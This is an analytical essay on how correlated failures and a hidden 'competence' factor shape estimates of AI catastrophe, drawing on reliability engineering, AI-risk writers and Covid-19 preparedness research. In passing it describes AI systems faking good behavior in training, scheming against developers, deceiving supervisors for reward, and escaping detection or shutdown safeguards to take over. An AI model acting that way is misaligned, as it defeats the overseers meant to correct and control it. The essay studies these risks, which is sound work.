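When competence comes in degrees, the chance of survival has no floor, because any world short of perfect competence is likely to fail a list that is hard enough. But the chance falls slowly. Doubling a long list roughly halves the chance of survival, whereas if the items were independent, doubling the list would square that chance, turning 1 in 1,000 into 1 in a million. In any such one-factor model, the chance of surviving an endless list tends toward the probability that C is exactly 1, meaning humanity never fails at anything. So there is a strict floor only if perfect competence has some probability or humanity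 can survive without going through the list, such as by the escape routes Soares mentioned.

The continuous version also changes which levels of competence matter most. With ten requirements, more than two thirds of the survival probability comes from the top tenth of the range, where C is above 0.9. Raising a civilization from poor to average competence would barely affect its prospects. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how likely humanity is to be extraordinarily competent, and someone who can give a sensible probability that humanity is competent may have no good estimate of that.

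Even a measured correlation between requirements would not determine the probability of survival. A smooth spread of competence (a beta distribution) can have the same average as the two-state example, 43.8 percent, and the same correlation of 0.31 between any two requirements. With ten requirements, however, it gives a 5.4 percent chance of survival, compared with 18.1 percent for the two-state model. The models differ in how much probability they assign to worlds that almost never fail. They give the same probabilities for every single requirement and every pair, so a forecaster who has looked only at pairs cannot tell them apart.

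### When any one safeguard would be enough

A shared cause raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe when humanity must meet every requirement, but lowers it when any one safeguard would be enough. Suppose there are three such safeguards, and each works 99 percent of the time in a competent world and 30 percent of the time in a low-competence one. If the chance of a competent world is 20 percent, each safeguard has a 43.8 percent chance of working overall. The chance that at least one works is then 72.6 percent, compared with 82.2 percent if the safeguards were independent.

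A backup is meant to work when the main protection fails, but if low competence makes the main protection fail, it will often make the backup fail too. Esary and colleagues proved that for associated events, the chance that all of them fail is at least the product of their separate chances of failing, and that the same holds for the chance that all of them succeed. Correlation therefore makes total success and total failure both more likely, and mixed results less likely.

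AI developers rely on this kind of redundancy. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines "defense in depth", the use of several safety techniques in the hope that at least one will work. In its example, ten techniques each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

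Most of the benefit of using several techniques disappears well before their failures are perfectly correlated. Suppose that in one case out of twenty the AI system is so difficult to control that each technique fails with 90 percent probability, and that in the remaining cases each fails just often enough to keep its overall failure rate at 10 percent. All ten techniques then fail together 1.7 percent of the time, which is far closer to the 10 percent expected under perfect correlation than to the one in ten billion expected if failures were independent.

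Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as an AI system that learns early in training to fake good behavior. They found that three cheap techniques share almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. Two of the techniques with the fewest weaknesses would be expensive, and Dung and Mai expect private companies to be reluctant to pay for them. One is a proposed AI that explains the world without pursuing goals, and the other is a method in which people break difficult tasks into easier ones. Dung and Mai called their analysis exploratory, and it rests more on argument than on tests. If it is right, low competence would lead developers under pressure to choose the cheap techniques, which would tend to fail together.

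### Between needing everything and needing one thing

Soares's list is somewhere between these extremes, because a success on one item can sometimes make up for a failure on another. The two-state model can represent this by requiring some number of successes out of ten. The chances for each world are the same as before.

| Humanity survives if it meets | Independent | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
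| all 10 | 0.026% | 18.1% |
| at least 9 | 0.4% | 19.9% |
| at least 7 | 8.9% | 20.8% |
| at least 6 | 23.7% | 23.8% |
| at least 5 | 46.4% | 32.0% |
| at least 1 | 99.7% | 97.7% |

With these numbers, the shared cause raises the estimated chance of survival if humanity needs seven or more successes, makes almost no difference at six, and lowers it at five or fewer. An optimist who appeals to correlation therefore has to believe that survival requires many successes, because correlation makes survival less likely if humanity has many alternative ways to survive.

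The right-hand column also varies much less than the middle one. As the number of required successes goes from six to ten, the estimate under independence changes by a factor of about 900, while the estimate with a shared cause stays between 18 and 24 percent, close to h. Two people who agreed about competence could therefore give similar odds even if they disagreed about how many of Soares's requirements are necessary.

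### Engineers met the same problem

Reliability engineers dealt with shared causes long before anyone applied the idea to AI. They call it a common-cause failure when a single event, such as a flood or a maintenance error, disables several components meant to back each other up. *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (Fleming, 1974) is an early treatment. The simplest method in use today, the beta factor model, assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components at once. The risk handbook of the NRC, America's nuclear regulator, covers this model along with several others.

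If two pumps each fail 1 percent of the time, and a shared cause accounts for a tenth of those failures, both fail together about 0.11 percent of the time. That is roughly eleven times the 0.01 percent expected if the failures were independent. Adding more pumps cannot bring the risk below 0.1 percent, a minimum that is the inverse of the survival floor.

Software raised a harder version of the problem, because copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Engineers therefore had separate teams write versions of the same program and used the majority output, hoping that teams working in isolation would make unrelated errors. In a NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why the errors could still be related. For each possible input, they considered the proportion of programmers whose programs would get it wrong. If some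 inputs are harder than others, that proportion varies, and even programs written in isolation will tend to fail on the same inputs.

They compared this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for independent coins. The extra percentage point is the variance in the probability of tails, as in the formula for two requirements. Independence would hold only if every input were equally hard.

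The extra failures can be much more serious when errors are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, programs fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and the designers want a system that fails less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but shared difficulty raises the number to seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe such dependence, and the gap between 5.4 and 18.1 percent for two equally correlated sets of requirements supports that doubt.

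Their analysis of majority voting shows that, as the number of programs grows, the system's failure rate approaches the probability of meeting an input that most programmers get wrong (inputs on which they split exactly evenly count half). In the two-state model, if humanity survives by meeting a majority of a very long list of requirements, its chance of survival approaches h whenever a is above one half and b is below it, even if a competent world makes many mistakes. A floor at h is therefore much easier to defend when humanity needs most things to go right than when it needs all of them.

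*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million cases each. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Redundancy still helped, but less than it would have with independent failures. Systems of three programs, in which two had to agree, were about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, although some of these systems were less reliable than some single programs.

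In these models the shared cause is the difficulty of the input, and the mathematics is the same even if the programmers' competence doesn't vary. Similarly with AI, if alignment might turn out to be either easy or very hard, many requirements could become easier or harder together at any level of competence. The two-state formula would still apply, but h would be the probability that alignment is easy, so we can't infer from the formula that the hidden variable is competence.

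There may be more than one shared cause. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the NASA model to teams that use different methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another, so the programs could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one in data from another experiment, which they considered rather contrived. Opposite weaknesses are useful when safeguards can replace each other, but dangerous when humanity needs every safeguard to work, because the conditions that favor one will undermine another, and the chance that both work can fall below the product of their separate probabilities.

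## Does competence decide the outcome?

The alignment problem could be so hard that any civilization would fail to solve it, however competent, just as Eckhardt and Lee's programmers failed on hard inputs. Step 3 of the argument, that a competent world would very probably survive, would then be wrong. Step 4, that a low-competence world would almost certainly not survive, could also be wrong, because an incompetent world might survive by luck. The probability of survival is close to the probability of a competent world only if both steps hold.

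### The problem and the response

Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) treats the difficulty of alignment and the quality of civilization's response as separate unknowns. He calls the first unknown the "problem profile". It consists of technical facts, such as which kinds of training lead an AI system to scheme against its developers, or how much a developer loses by keeping a system's reasoning readable. People can't change these facts, and nobody knows yet what they are.

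The competence profile is the range of problem profiles on which civilization would avoid losing control of AI. If alignment proves too hard, a civilization can still avoid losing control by giving up some of the benefits of superintelligence.

To find the overall chance of success, Carlsmith multiplies the probability of each problem profile by the chance that civilization copes with it, and adds up the results:

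P(success) = sum over all problem profiles of P(profile) × P(success | profile)

His definition of competence can't simply replace the one in the hidden-variable argument. If a competent civilization means one that copes with the problem it faces, step 3 is true by definition, and asking whether the world is competent is the same as asking whether it will survive. The argument is informative only if people can recognize competence beforehand, for example from how well institutions notice and solve other kinds of serious problems.

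### A competent world that fails

A competent world could survive a hard alignment problem by refusing to build AI it can't align. It would still fail if refusing were also too hard. Carlsmith describes an extreme case in which an algorithmic breakthrough suddenly lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence, and attack is so much easier than defense that any one of these systems could take over the world.

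Suppose this happens to a world whose governments agreed on strict limits years earlier, whose companies obeyed them, and whose best researchers worked on alignment. To survive, it would have to control every phone on the planet. Carlsmith warns that planning for such cases leads to highly coercive and centralized global government, and a sensible civilization might have decided against that. It would then be destroyed despite its excellent institutions.

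Carlsmith doesn't think people should aim for safety in every imaginable case. But he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and it troubles him that so many approaches seem to include no plan for surviving if it is.

The table applies his rule to three levels of difficulty, with invented numbers.

| | Easy | Hard | Extremely hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of facing this problem | 20% | 50% | 30% | |
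| A competent world survives | 99% | 90% | 10% | 67.8% |
| A low-competence world survives | 60% | 5% | 0% | 14.5% |

If the probability of a competent world is 20 percent, the total probability of survival is 25.2 percent (0.2 × 0.678 + 0.8 × 0.145). The two figures are fairly close only because competent worlds fail about a third of the time, which partly offsets the survival of some low-competence worlds. Low-competence worlds account for nearly half of all survival. If the three levels of difficulty instead had probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 percent, a competent world would survive only 43 percent of the time, and the total would drop to 14.6 percent.

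Both worlds face the same odds of each problem in the table because good government doesn't change the technical facts. Carlsmith made much the same point in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where he thought how easy alignment is was largely uncorrelated with how well civilization responds. A competent world can choose a safer way to build AI, but that only affects its chance of coping with a given problem, not which problem it faces.

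### Success by luck

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Success without dignity* (2023) that humanity could survive without handling AI well. The title alludes to Yudkowsky's use of "dignity" to mean how seriously humanity tries to save itself. Karnofsky imagined a future in which the research fields and communities focused on existential risk from misaligned AI barely grow in size or influence after 2023 and have no surprising insights. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover in that future above 10 percent.

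In his account, the first task is to make AI systems of roughly human ability safe, which he thought could be trivial or extremely hard. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may already have the ordinary concept of doing what a supervisor intends, and a little more training might be enough to make it act on that concept. Companies might also attack their own systems to find faults, if only for fear of lawsuits, or train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous.

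This hope rested partly on how companies trained models at the time, which was mostly by text prediction, with very little reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results. Karnofsky guessed that training methods would get worse in this respect, and they have. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning over long tasks, which gives a system more opportunities to earn rewards by deceiving its supervisors.

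Even if some developers can build safe systems, others may build dangerous ones through carelessness or malice. Karnofsky expected safe AI to do much to prevent this. It might discover a cheap alignment method that everyone adopts, or help demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose standards and monitor compliance. It might also become so good at repairing security holes that people could contain very capable systems. He thought that if safe systems greatly outnumbered dangerous ones, they could help people keep it that way.

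He expected society's handling of AI to look like a "dumpster fire", with many silly decisions and with reckless people at even the best laboratories. But he thought most successful human ventures look like that up close, and he cited smallpox eradication as a success. Badly flawed measures may still work, just as a bed net with big holes may still prevent malaria.

Karnofsky discussed three objections, each of which he thought less than 50 percent likely to hold: AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from human-level systems, capable systems might be hard to build without ambitious goals of their own, and a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones. If any one of these would be fatal, all three must be wrong, so there is less reason for hope than the separate figures suggest. At 40 percent each, the chance that all three are wrong is 22 percent if they are independent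 and 60 percent if they are all true or all false together, both still well above 10 percent.

He assumed little growth in AI safety as a field, but some of his routes need governments that respond to evidence and companies that invest sensibly, so his scenario isn't quite a low-competence world. A world with neither probably has a worse chance than the one he estimated.

### What Karnofsky's critics replied

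One reader answered that the people who introduce revolutionary technologies have almost never shown much foresight about long-term consequences, citing social media, the food industry's part in obesity, and the effects of online dating on family life. The reader argued that humanity has never really controlled technological progress, so a good outcome would take a radical improvement on the usual course of events, and expecting one by luck "seems far-fetched". These examples are good evidence that developers lack foresight but weaker evidence that this is fatal, because society survived all of them. The reader also conceded that such general comparisons count for far less than arguments about how hard alignment is.

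Another reader suggested judging the odds by how other animals have fared under human dominance, though they called this a low-quality guide. House cats do well and rats get by. Whales and gorillas came close to disaster before people started to protect them, farm animals live badly, and some species are extinct. Few of these outcomes would count as success if they happened to humanity.

Other readers thought alignment had turned out easier than people once feared. One argued that AI systems learn human values readily because people write about them so much, and that large, curated collections of text about them might be enough to align a superintelligence. A critic answered that a system may know in great detail what makes people happy without caring about it. Models trained on human writing also absorb ambition and competitiveness, and human autocrats are a discouraging precedent for combining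 such traits with unchecked power.

This disagreement is about the problem profile, and it matters most for low-competence worlds. In the table above, changing the problem from hard to easy raises a competent world's chance of survival from 90 to 99 percent, but raises a low-competence world's chance from 5 to 60 percent.

### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives a more systematic list of ways to survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. Humanity could ban the research needed to make it that powerful. Powerful systems could have goals that give them no reason to destroy us. People could reliably detect and disable any system that does have such a reason. The paper's time horizon is a few thousand years, and its definition of failing to survive includes near-extinction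 and the loss of meaningful human choice.

Destruction requires all four routes to fail. Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chance that scientific barriers fail by the chance that a ban fails if there are no such barriers, and so on down the list. They illustrate the method with imaginary forecasters. The table shows the probability each forecaster gives that a route works if the routes to its left have failed. The last column, added here, shows the risk if bans and detection never work.

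| Forecaster | Scientific barriers | Ban | AI goals | Detection | Risk of destruction | Risk without bans or detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.3% | 25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 45% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 76% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

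Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers as unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 percent. Someone who gives the first two routes a combined 80 percent chance must give the last two a combined chance of more than 75 percent to keep the risk below 5 percent. The moderate optimist's figure deserves the same suspicion Soares had of Carlsmith's 5 percent, because anyone who answers "maybe" to four questions will arrive at it. If a ban fails because governments are incompetent, the chance that they can run a good detection system should also fall.

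The four routes differ greatly in how much competence they need. Scientific barriers need none, since they work without anyone doing anything, but they may be the least likely to last. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI systems could help improve AI, and that millions of systems with roughly human ability might be dangerous enough without superintelligence. They think doubts about today's methods matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years.

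AI could end up with goals that spare humanity through good alignment research or through luck. It wouldn't have to be benevolent, since a system interested only in obscure mathematics might leave people alone. But that luck may not last. If such a system flew off into space, AI companies would keep building new ones until they had one they could use. A system that began with no interest in harming people could also come into conflict with them over resources or over their attempts to control it.

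A ban requires decision-makers to accept that the danger outweighs the benefits, and then to coordinate even though each would gain from continuing to develop AI. This takes a kind of competence but not wisdom, since leaders might ban powerful AI to protect their own authority. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a ban that follows a faked accident.

Detection needs the most competence over the longest time. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human overseer or a shutdown switch, and small risks accumulate. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 37 percent. Harms's objection to using the same guess for every year applies here too, because a civilization that had controlled its AI for five centuries would probably have found a dependable method. But it would have to survive the early centuries first, and Cappelen and colleagues expect new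 capabilities to sometimes outpace existing safeguards.

A low-competence world that can neither agree on a ban nor keep up detection could still survive because of scientific barriers or the AI's goals. Even on the pessimist's estimates in the table, these two routes alone give a 19 percent chance of survival. That is probably too high for a very incompetent world, since part of the 10 percent for AI goals must come from skilled alignment work. A pessimist like Soares would also give both routes much lower odds. Still, competence has little to do with whether scientific barriers exist.

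### Incompetence that lowers the risk

In 2021, Carlsmith suggested to Soares that some incompetence could help. He was thinking of the public's distrust of nuclear power and cloning, its strong reactions to small accidents with self-driving cars, and heavy regulation. He also expected long delays between when an AI system is developed and when it is widely used, mainly because of bureaucracy and other friction. He didn't assume that everyone would handle the danger responsibly.

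Public reaction to a technology doesn't follow the number of deaths it causes. Cappelen and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which injured nobody but greatly hindered the building of reactors. By their figures, air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill over a million, yet governments haven't banned cars or the sources of air pollution. Whether people treat AI like reactors or like cars may therefore depend less on their competence than on what the first accidents look like. Cappelen and colleagues think a ban is more likely if AI clearly caused the accident and no simple correction would have prevented it.

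Suppose able regulators in one world let skilled companies develop AI quickly, and good alignment researchers run out of time. In another world, a clumsy government misunderstands a minor accident and closes most large data centers for thirty years. The first world is more competent by any ordinary measure, but the second may be more likely to survive. If so, a single scale of competence doesn't rank worlds by risk. The inequality for lists of requirements is also no longer guaranteed, because the guarantee assumed that more competence never hurts.

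Skill at preventing accidents could do harm. In a scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Since the city is unharmed, nobody restricts AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing an accident avoids its direct harm and may hardly change the chance of a ban.

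Calling everything that lowers the risk a form of competence would keep the single scale, but it again defines competence by its results. Carlsmith went some way toward this in 2025, when he listed public wariness of AI products under the ability to restrain AI development, one of the three main factors in his account of competence. A forecaster who uses the word this way can't infer how competent the world is from how well governments handled a pandemic, because a government that handled it badly could still restrict AI out of fear.

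### The pessimists' reply

Soares doubted that useful overreactions would come when needed. In his comments on Carlsmith's report, he pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. He thought its benefits were very dubious and its risks huge, and saw only a handful of academics defending it. Yet he expected no worldwide ban, even after the pandemic. He expected even less restraint on AI, which has large, visible benefits and enormous business interests behind it. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but thought the reactions to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were instructive too. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) used the response to Covid-19 to argue again that governments wouldn't react adequately.

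Soares also expected few accidents of the right size, because an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would be close to one that could kill everybody. Carlsmith described a rogue system that kills 50 million people before the world regains control by shutting down the internet. Soares agreed that this might change the politics, but thought an event in such a narrow range was unlikely. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the assumption of a narrow range looks weaker now, partly because AI systems have turned out to have uneven capabilities and partly because progress may be more gradual than expected.

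The pessimists' best reply is Soares's argument, which doesn't depend on how the public behaves. It only requires that alignment be too hard to complete in the time between one team getting a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. He likens hoping that alignment will be easy enough to a programmer hoping that new code will have no bugs. If he is right, Karnofsky's kind of luck is rare, and an ill-conceived ban only postpones the danger.

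Postponing the relevant systems would still help a lot by Soares's own estimates, since he gave humanity much better odds if they arrived after 2070. A restriction that lasted for decades could improve those odds even if governments imposed it for foolish reasons, provided it didn't also stop alignment research. His reply therefore works better against luck with alignment than against luck with timing.

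### What a 90 percent estimate assumes

Let s be the chance that a competent world survives, and t the chance that a low-competence world does. The corrected formula is:

Survival = h·s + (1 − h)·t

In the earlier version, each world had to meet all n requirements, so s was aⁿ and t was bⁿ. Now s can also account for the possibility that the problem is too hard for anyone, and t for easy alignment, scientific barriers and helpful overreactions.

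Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the world is competent. If competent worlds always survive and low-competence worlds never do, the risk of catastrophe is 90 percent. The table shows how the risk changes when neither outcome is certain.

| Chance that a low-competence world survives (t) | Risk if s is 100% | Risk if s is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 92% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
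| 10% | 81% | 83% |
| 20% | 72% | 74% |
| 30% | 63% | 65% |

For this pessimist, a change in t affects the risk nine times as much as an equal change in s, because a low-competence world is nine times as likely. With s at 80 percent, the risk stays at 90 percent or more only if t is no higher than about 2 percent. The pessimist must therefore be about 98 percent sure that an incompetent civilization won't survive by any route, in addition to being confident that civilization is incompetent. If alignment turned out to be easy in one low-competence world in ten and, independently, an overreaction stopped AI development in one in ten, t would be 19 percent.

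In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent in a world with a great deal of political will to prevent it, and at 75 percent in one where hardly anybody makes a dedicated effort. Political will is only one part of competence, and a takeover needn't mean extinction, but used as rough values for the two worlds, these figures make s 93 percent and t 25 percent. The risk is then 68 percent when the probability of a competent world is 10 percent, and 41 percent when it is 50 percent. On these numbers, competence makes a large difference, but the risk can't exceed 75 percent even if the probability of a competent world is zero.

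## Is institutional competence one thing?

When Soares treats the American response to Covid-19 as evidence about AI, he assumes that competence carries over from one kind of problem to another. Political scientists and epidemiologists have tested similar ideas by asking whether a government that does one thing well usually does other things well, and whether scores for a country's institutions predicted how it would fare in the pandemic.

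### The pattern a single cause would leave

If one hidden factor drives several kinds of performance, they should all be positively correlated. If nothing else links them, the correlation between any two is the product of their correlations with that factor. Suppose that, across countries, competence has a correlation of 0.9 with tax collection, 0.8 with disease control, 0.7 with aviation safety and 0.6 with bank supervision. The correlation between tax collection and disease control should then be 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), and the correlation between aviation safety and bank supervision should be 0.42 (0.7 × 0.6).

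There are three ways to divide these four tasks into two pairs. In each case, multiplying one pair's correlation by the other's gives about 0.30. Researchers can check whether the three products match without observing competence itself. If tax collection and bank supervision depended on one skill, and disease control and aviation safety on another, the products would not all be equal.

The psychologist Charles Spearman found roughly this pattern in school marks and test results, and in 1904 he took it as evidence of general intelligence. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that it can arise without any general factor. If each test draws on a random selection from many small, unrelated abilities, the selections overlap and the scores correlate in much the same way. Governments could work like this too. Disease control and aviation safety both need accurate records, honest inspectors and clear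 lines of command, and a country could have any of these without the others.

Positive correlations may also have other explanations. One success may directly cause another. For example, honest courts may reduce corruption, which makes taxes easier to collect. Wealth may pay for improvements in all three. Where the scores are expert opinions, a rater's general impression of a country may influence every score they give it.

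Most of these explanations would make joint success more likely than the product of the separate probabilities, but they have different implications for tasks that nobody has tried yet. If general competence causes the correlations, a government that collects taxes well will probably regulate AI well too, but if the correlations come from particular links between courts and tax offices, a government's tax record is weak evidence of how well it would regulate AI.

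### Six indicators that move together

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators project scores more than 200 countries on six qualities: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, rule of law and control of corruption. Langbein and Knack (2010), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, tested whether these are six distinct qualities. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could account for a set of correlations, and confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a model chosen in advance fits the data. They also used path analysis, which tests proposed causal links among the indicators themselves.

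In Langbein and Knack's measurement model, an unobserved quality called good government drives all six indicators. In their causal model, the other five indicators influence corruption. Both models fitted well, and they concluded that the six appear to measure the same broad concept. In an earlier version, *The worldwide governance indicators and tautology* (2008), they made the narrower claim that each index reflects people's perceptions of governance in general. They thought the same was true of Transparency International's corruption index, and that researchers and aid donors often misuse such scores by treating them as separate measurements.

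Daniel Kaufmann, Aart Kraay and Massimo Mastruzzi, the economists who compile the indicators, replied scornfully in *Response to “The Worldwide Governance Indicators”* (2010). They described a statistics class that one of them had taught as a graduate student. He would point out that people with a university education earn more, and ask why. His students always gave two answers: universities teach skills that employers pay for, or cleverness both gets people into university and raises their earnings.

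Kaufmann and his co-authors then imagined Langbein and Knack in that class. The pair would test the first answer by using education to predict earnings, and would find a good fit. They would test the second by measuring the correlation between the two, and would find it high. They would say that the data strongly supported both answers, then conclude that the figures for education and earnings must be worthless.

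The two tests agree because both results depend only on the correlation between the two variables. In a simple regression, the usual measure of fit is the square of that correlation. The correlation also determines the share of variation explained by a factor extracted from the two variables. Kaufmann and colleagues called the two models observationally equivalent because both predict strongly correlated indicators, which is all the data show.

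They also objected that the causal model assumes nothing outside it affects both corruption and the other indicators. A hidden common cause would violate that assumption, so Langbein and Knack could not rely on it while also proposing such a cause. Causation might also run the other way, because corruption can weaken confidence in democratic institutions. Separating these possibilities takes a randomized experiment, or an event that changes one indicator for reasons unrelated to the others, and Langbein and Knack had neither. Proving a common cause would still not discredit the indicators, just as the link between schooling and pay does not show that economists measure schooling badly.

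The reply is right about causes, but by considering only two indicators it understates what factor analysis can show. A single factor can reproduce any positive correlation between two indicators. Six indicators have fifteen correlations, and a one-factor model can adjust only six numbers, the strength of each indicator's link to the factor, so it can fail to fit. A good fit is therefore informative, although Thomson's example shows that it would not prove a common cause.

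Both sides accept that the indicators are strongly correlated, which helps the argument about AI but is not enough to establish it. Soares's argument depends on general competence extending to a problem no government has dealt with before, and we would see the same correlations if honest courts, free elections and clean administration merely supported one another.

### The abilities of states

Later researchers have mostly studied state capacity, meaning a state's ability to carry out its policies. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman 2021) divides it into three abilities: raising revenue (extractive capacity), defending territory and enforcing the law (coercive capacity), and developing policy, delivering services and regulating business (administrative capacity). The paper treats overall capacity as a latent variable and estimates it for each country and year from 1960 to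 2015. It found that the three abilities were closely related.

Hanson and Sigman had expected this because the abilities support each other. A state needs some force to collect taxes and taxes to pay for its force, and both tasks require officials who keep good records. Hanson and Sigman cite the economists Besley and Persson, who argued that investing in one part of the state strengthens the motive to invest in another. This mutual reinforcement over decades explains why the abilities of established states correlate, but a new agency to oversee AI would not have had that time.

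Attempts to separate the abilities statistically have given mixed results. Hanson and Sigman describe two such attempts. In one, military spending belonged to the same factor as a high-quality bureaucracy. In the other, large armies were equally common in states with weak and strong administration. The mixed results may be partly because an army's size is a poor measure of what it can do.

Seven popular measures of state capacity also correlate strongly with one another, and a single component accounts for about 87 percent of their variation. But Vaccaro warns in a doctoral thesis that the choice of measure can lead to completely different interpretations, mainly because the measures differ on particular countries. A strong correlation across more than a hundred countries may therefore be a poor guide for a forecaster interested in only two or three.

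Hanson and Sigman deliberately left political choices out of their measure, because a state may be able to do something and decide not to. They cite Francis Fukuyama's observation that the American state attempts relatively little but is very strong within those limits. Soares complained that governments would not choose to ban gain-of-function research, and a government able to inspect every large data center might likewise choose not to inspect them. High state capacity would make a ban on dangerous AI easier to enforce, but it would not make a government more likely to order one.

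### A test that began in 2020

The pandemic was a better test than comparing scores with each other, because experts had rated countries' readiness before it began. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first, with 83.5. Ninety-six countries had also gone through the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment run by the World Health Organization (WHO).

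Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that these two ratings of countries' preparedness agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82. But by July 2020 countries with higher ratings had reported somewhat more Covid-19 deaths per million people, with correlations of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the WHO's Joint External Evaluation. In models that included the share of people aged 65 and over, that share predicted deaths, but neither rating was a significant predictor.

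These early figures were misleading in at least two ways. Countries with good laboratories and registries detect more of their Covid-19 deaths, and they tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die if infected. The result also reversed over time. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that the correlation between preparedness and death rates in the larger European Union countries and Britain was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

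In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to correct both errors for 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal times) so that a country could not look successful by failing to test. To correct for age, they compared each country's total with the number it would have had if its people had died of Covid-19 at American rates for their age. Before the age correction, better prepared countries tended to have slightly more excess deaths (a correlation of +0.11). Afterwards they tended to have fewer (−0.39), and the link remained when the researchers accounted for national income.

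A correlation of −0.39 means that preparedness accounts for about 15 percent of the differences between countries. The correlation also depends on the source of the death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, and it disappeared when they substituted figures from the WHO or *The Economist*. Two members of the team, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped write the index.

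The index's "risk environment" category, which covers general conditions such as effective government, public confidence, inequality and infrastructure, did better. Its correlation with mortality was −0.59, and it was the only category that still predicted lower mortality with all three sets of estimates. The correlation was −0.12 for having rehearsed an emergency plan and −0.03 for having an emergency operations system. This is what one would expect if a general factor matters more than specific preparations, although the category also includes conditions, such as inequality, that few people would call competence.

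### Preparedness or trust?

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, which covered 177 countries. They looked separately at how many people caught the virus and how many of the infected died, and adjusted both for conditions that governments could do little about in a crisis. Neither preparedness ratings nor measures of health-care capacity were meaningfully linked to either outcome. But countries had fewer infections where more people said that most others can be trusted, where trust in government was higher, and where there was less corruption.

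If the relationship is causal, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level everywhere would have prevented about 40 percent of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13 percent. These effects are large, yet the preparedness ratings mostly left out trust. On a smaller scale, *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* also reports lower mortality where Americans trusted each other more.

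*Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong* (2026) attributes the belief that trust mattered and preparation did not to undercounted deaths and poor statistical methods. That criticism is fair for the studies from 2020, but less so for Bollyky and colleagues, who had corrected for undercounting and age and relied on the same institute in Seattle as Ledesma and colleagues. The two teams differed more in what they adjusted for. Bollyky and colleagues also removed the effects of income, body weight, air pollution and several other conditions before they tested preparedness.

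Neither adjusting for income and health nor leaving them unadjusted is neutral. If good government makes a country rich and healthy, adjusting for income and health removes part of its effect. If wealth saves lives by itself, failing to adjust for it attributes the effect of wealth to institutions.

Bollyky and colleagues also provide direct evidence on whether governments that succeed at one task succeed at others. Iceland and Singapore largely prevented both infection and death, while India, Bolivia and Peru did badly at both. But Taiwan and Vietnam prevented infections well and lost a high proportion of the people who fell ill, and Georgia and Qatar did the reverse. The same governments handled both tasks in a single emergency, yet performance on one did not reliably predict performance on the other.

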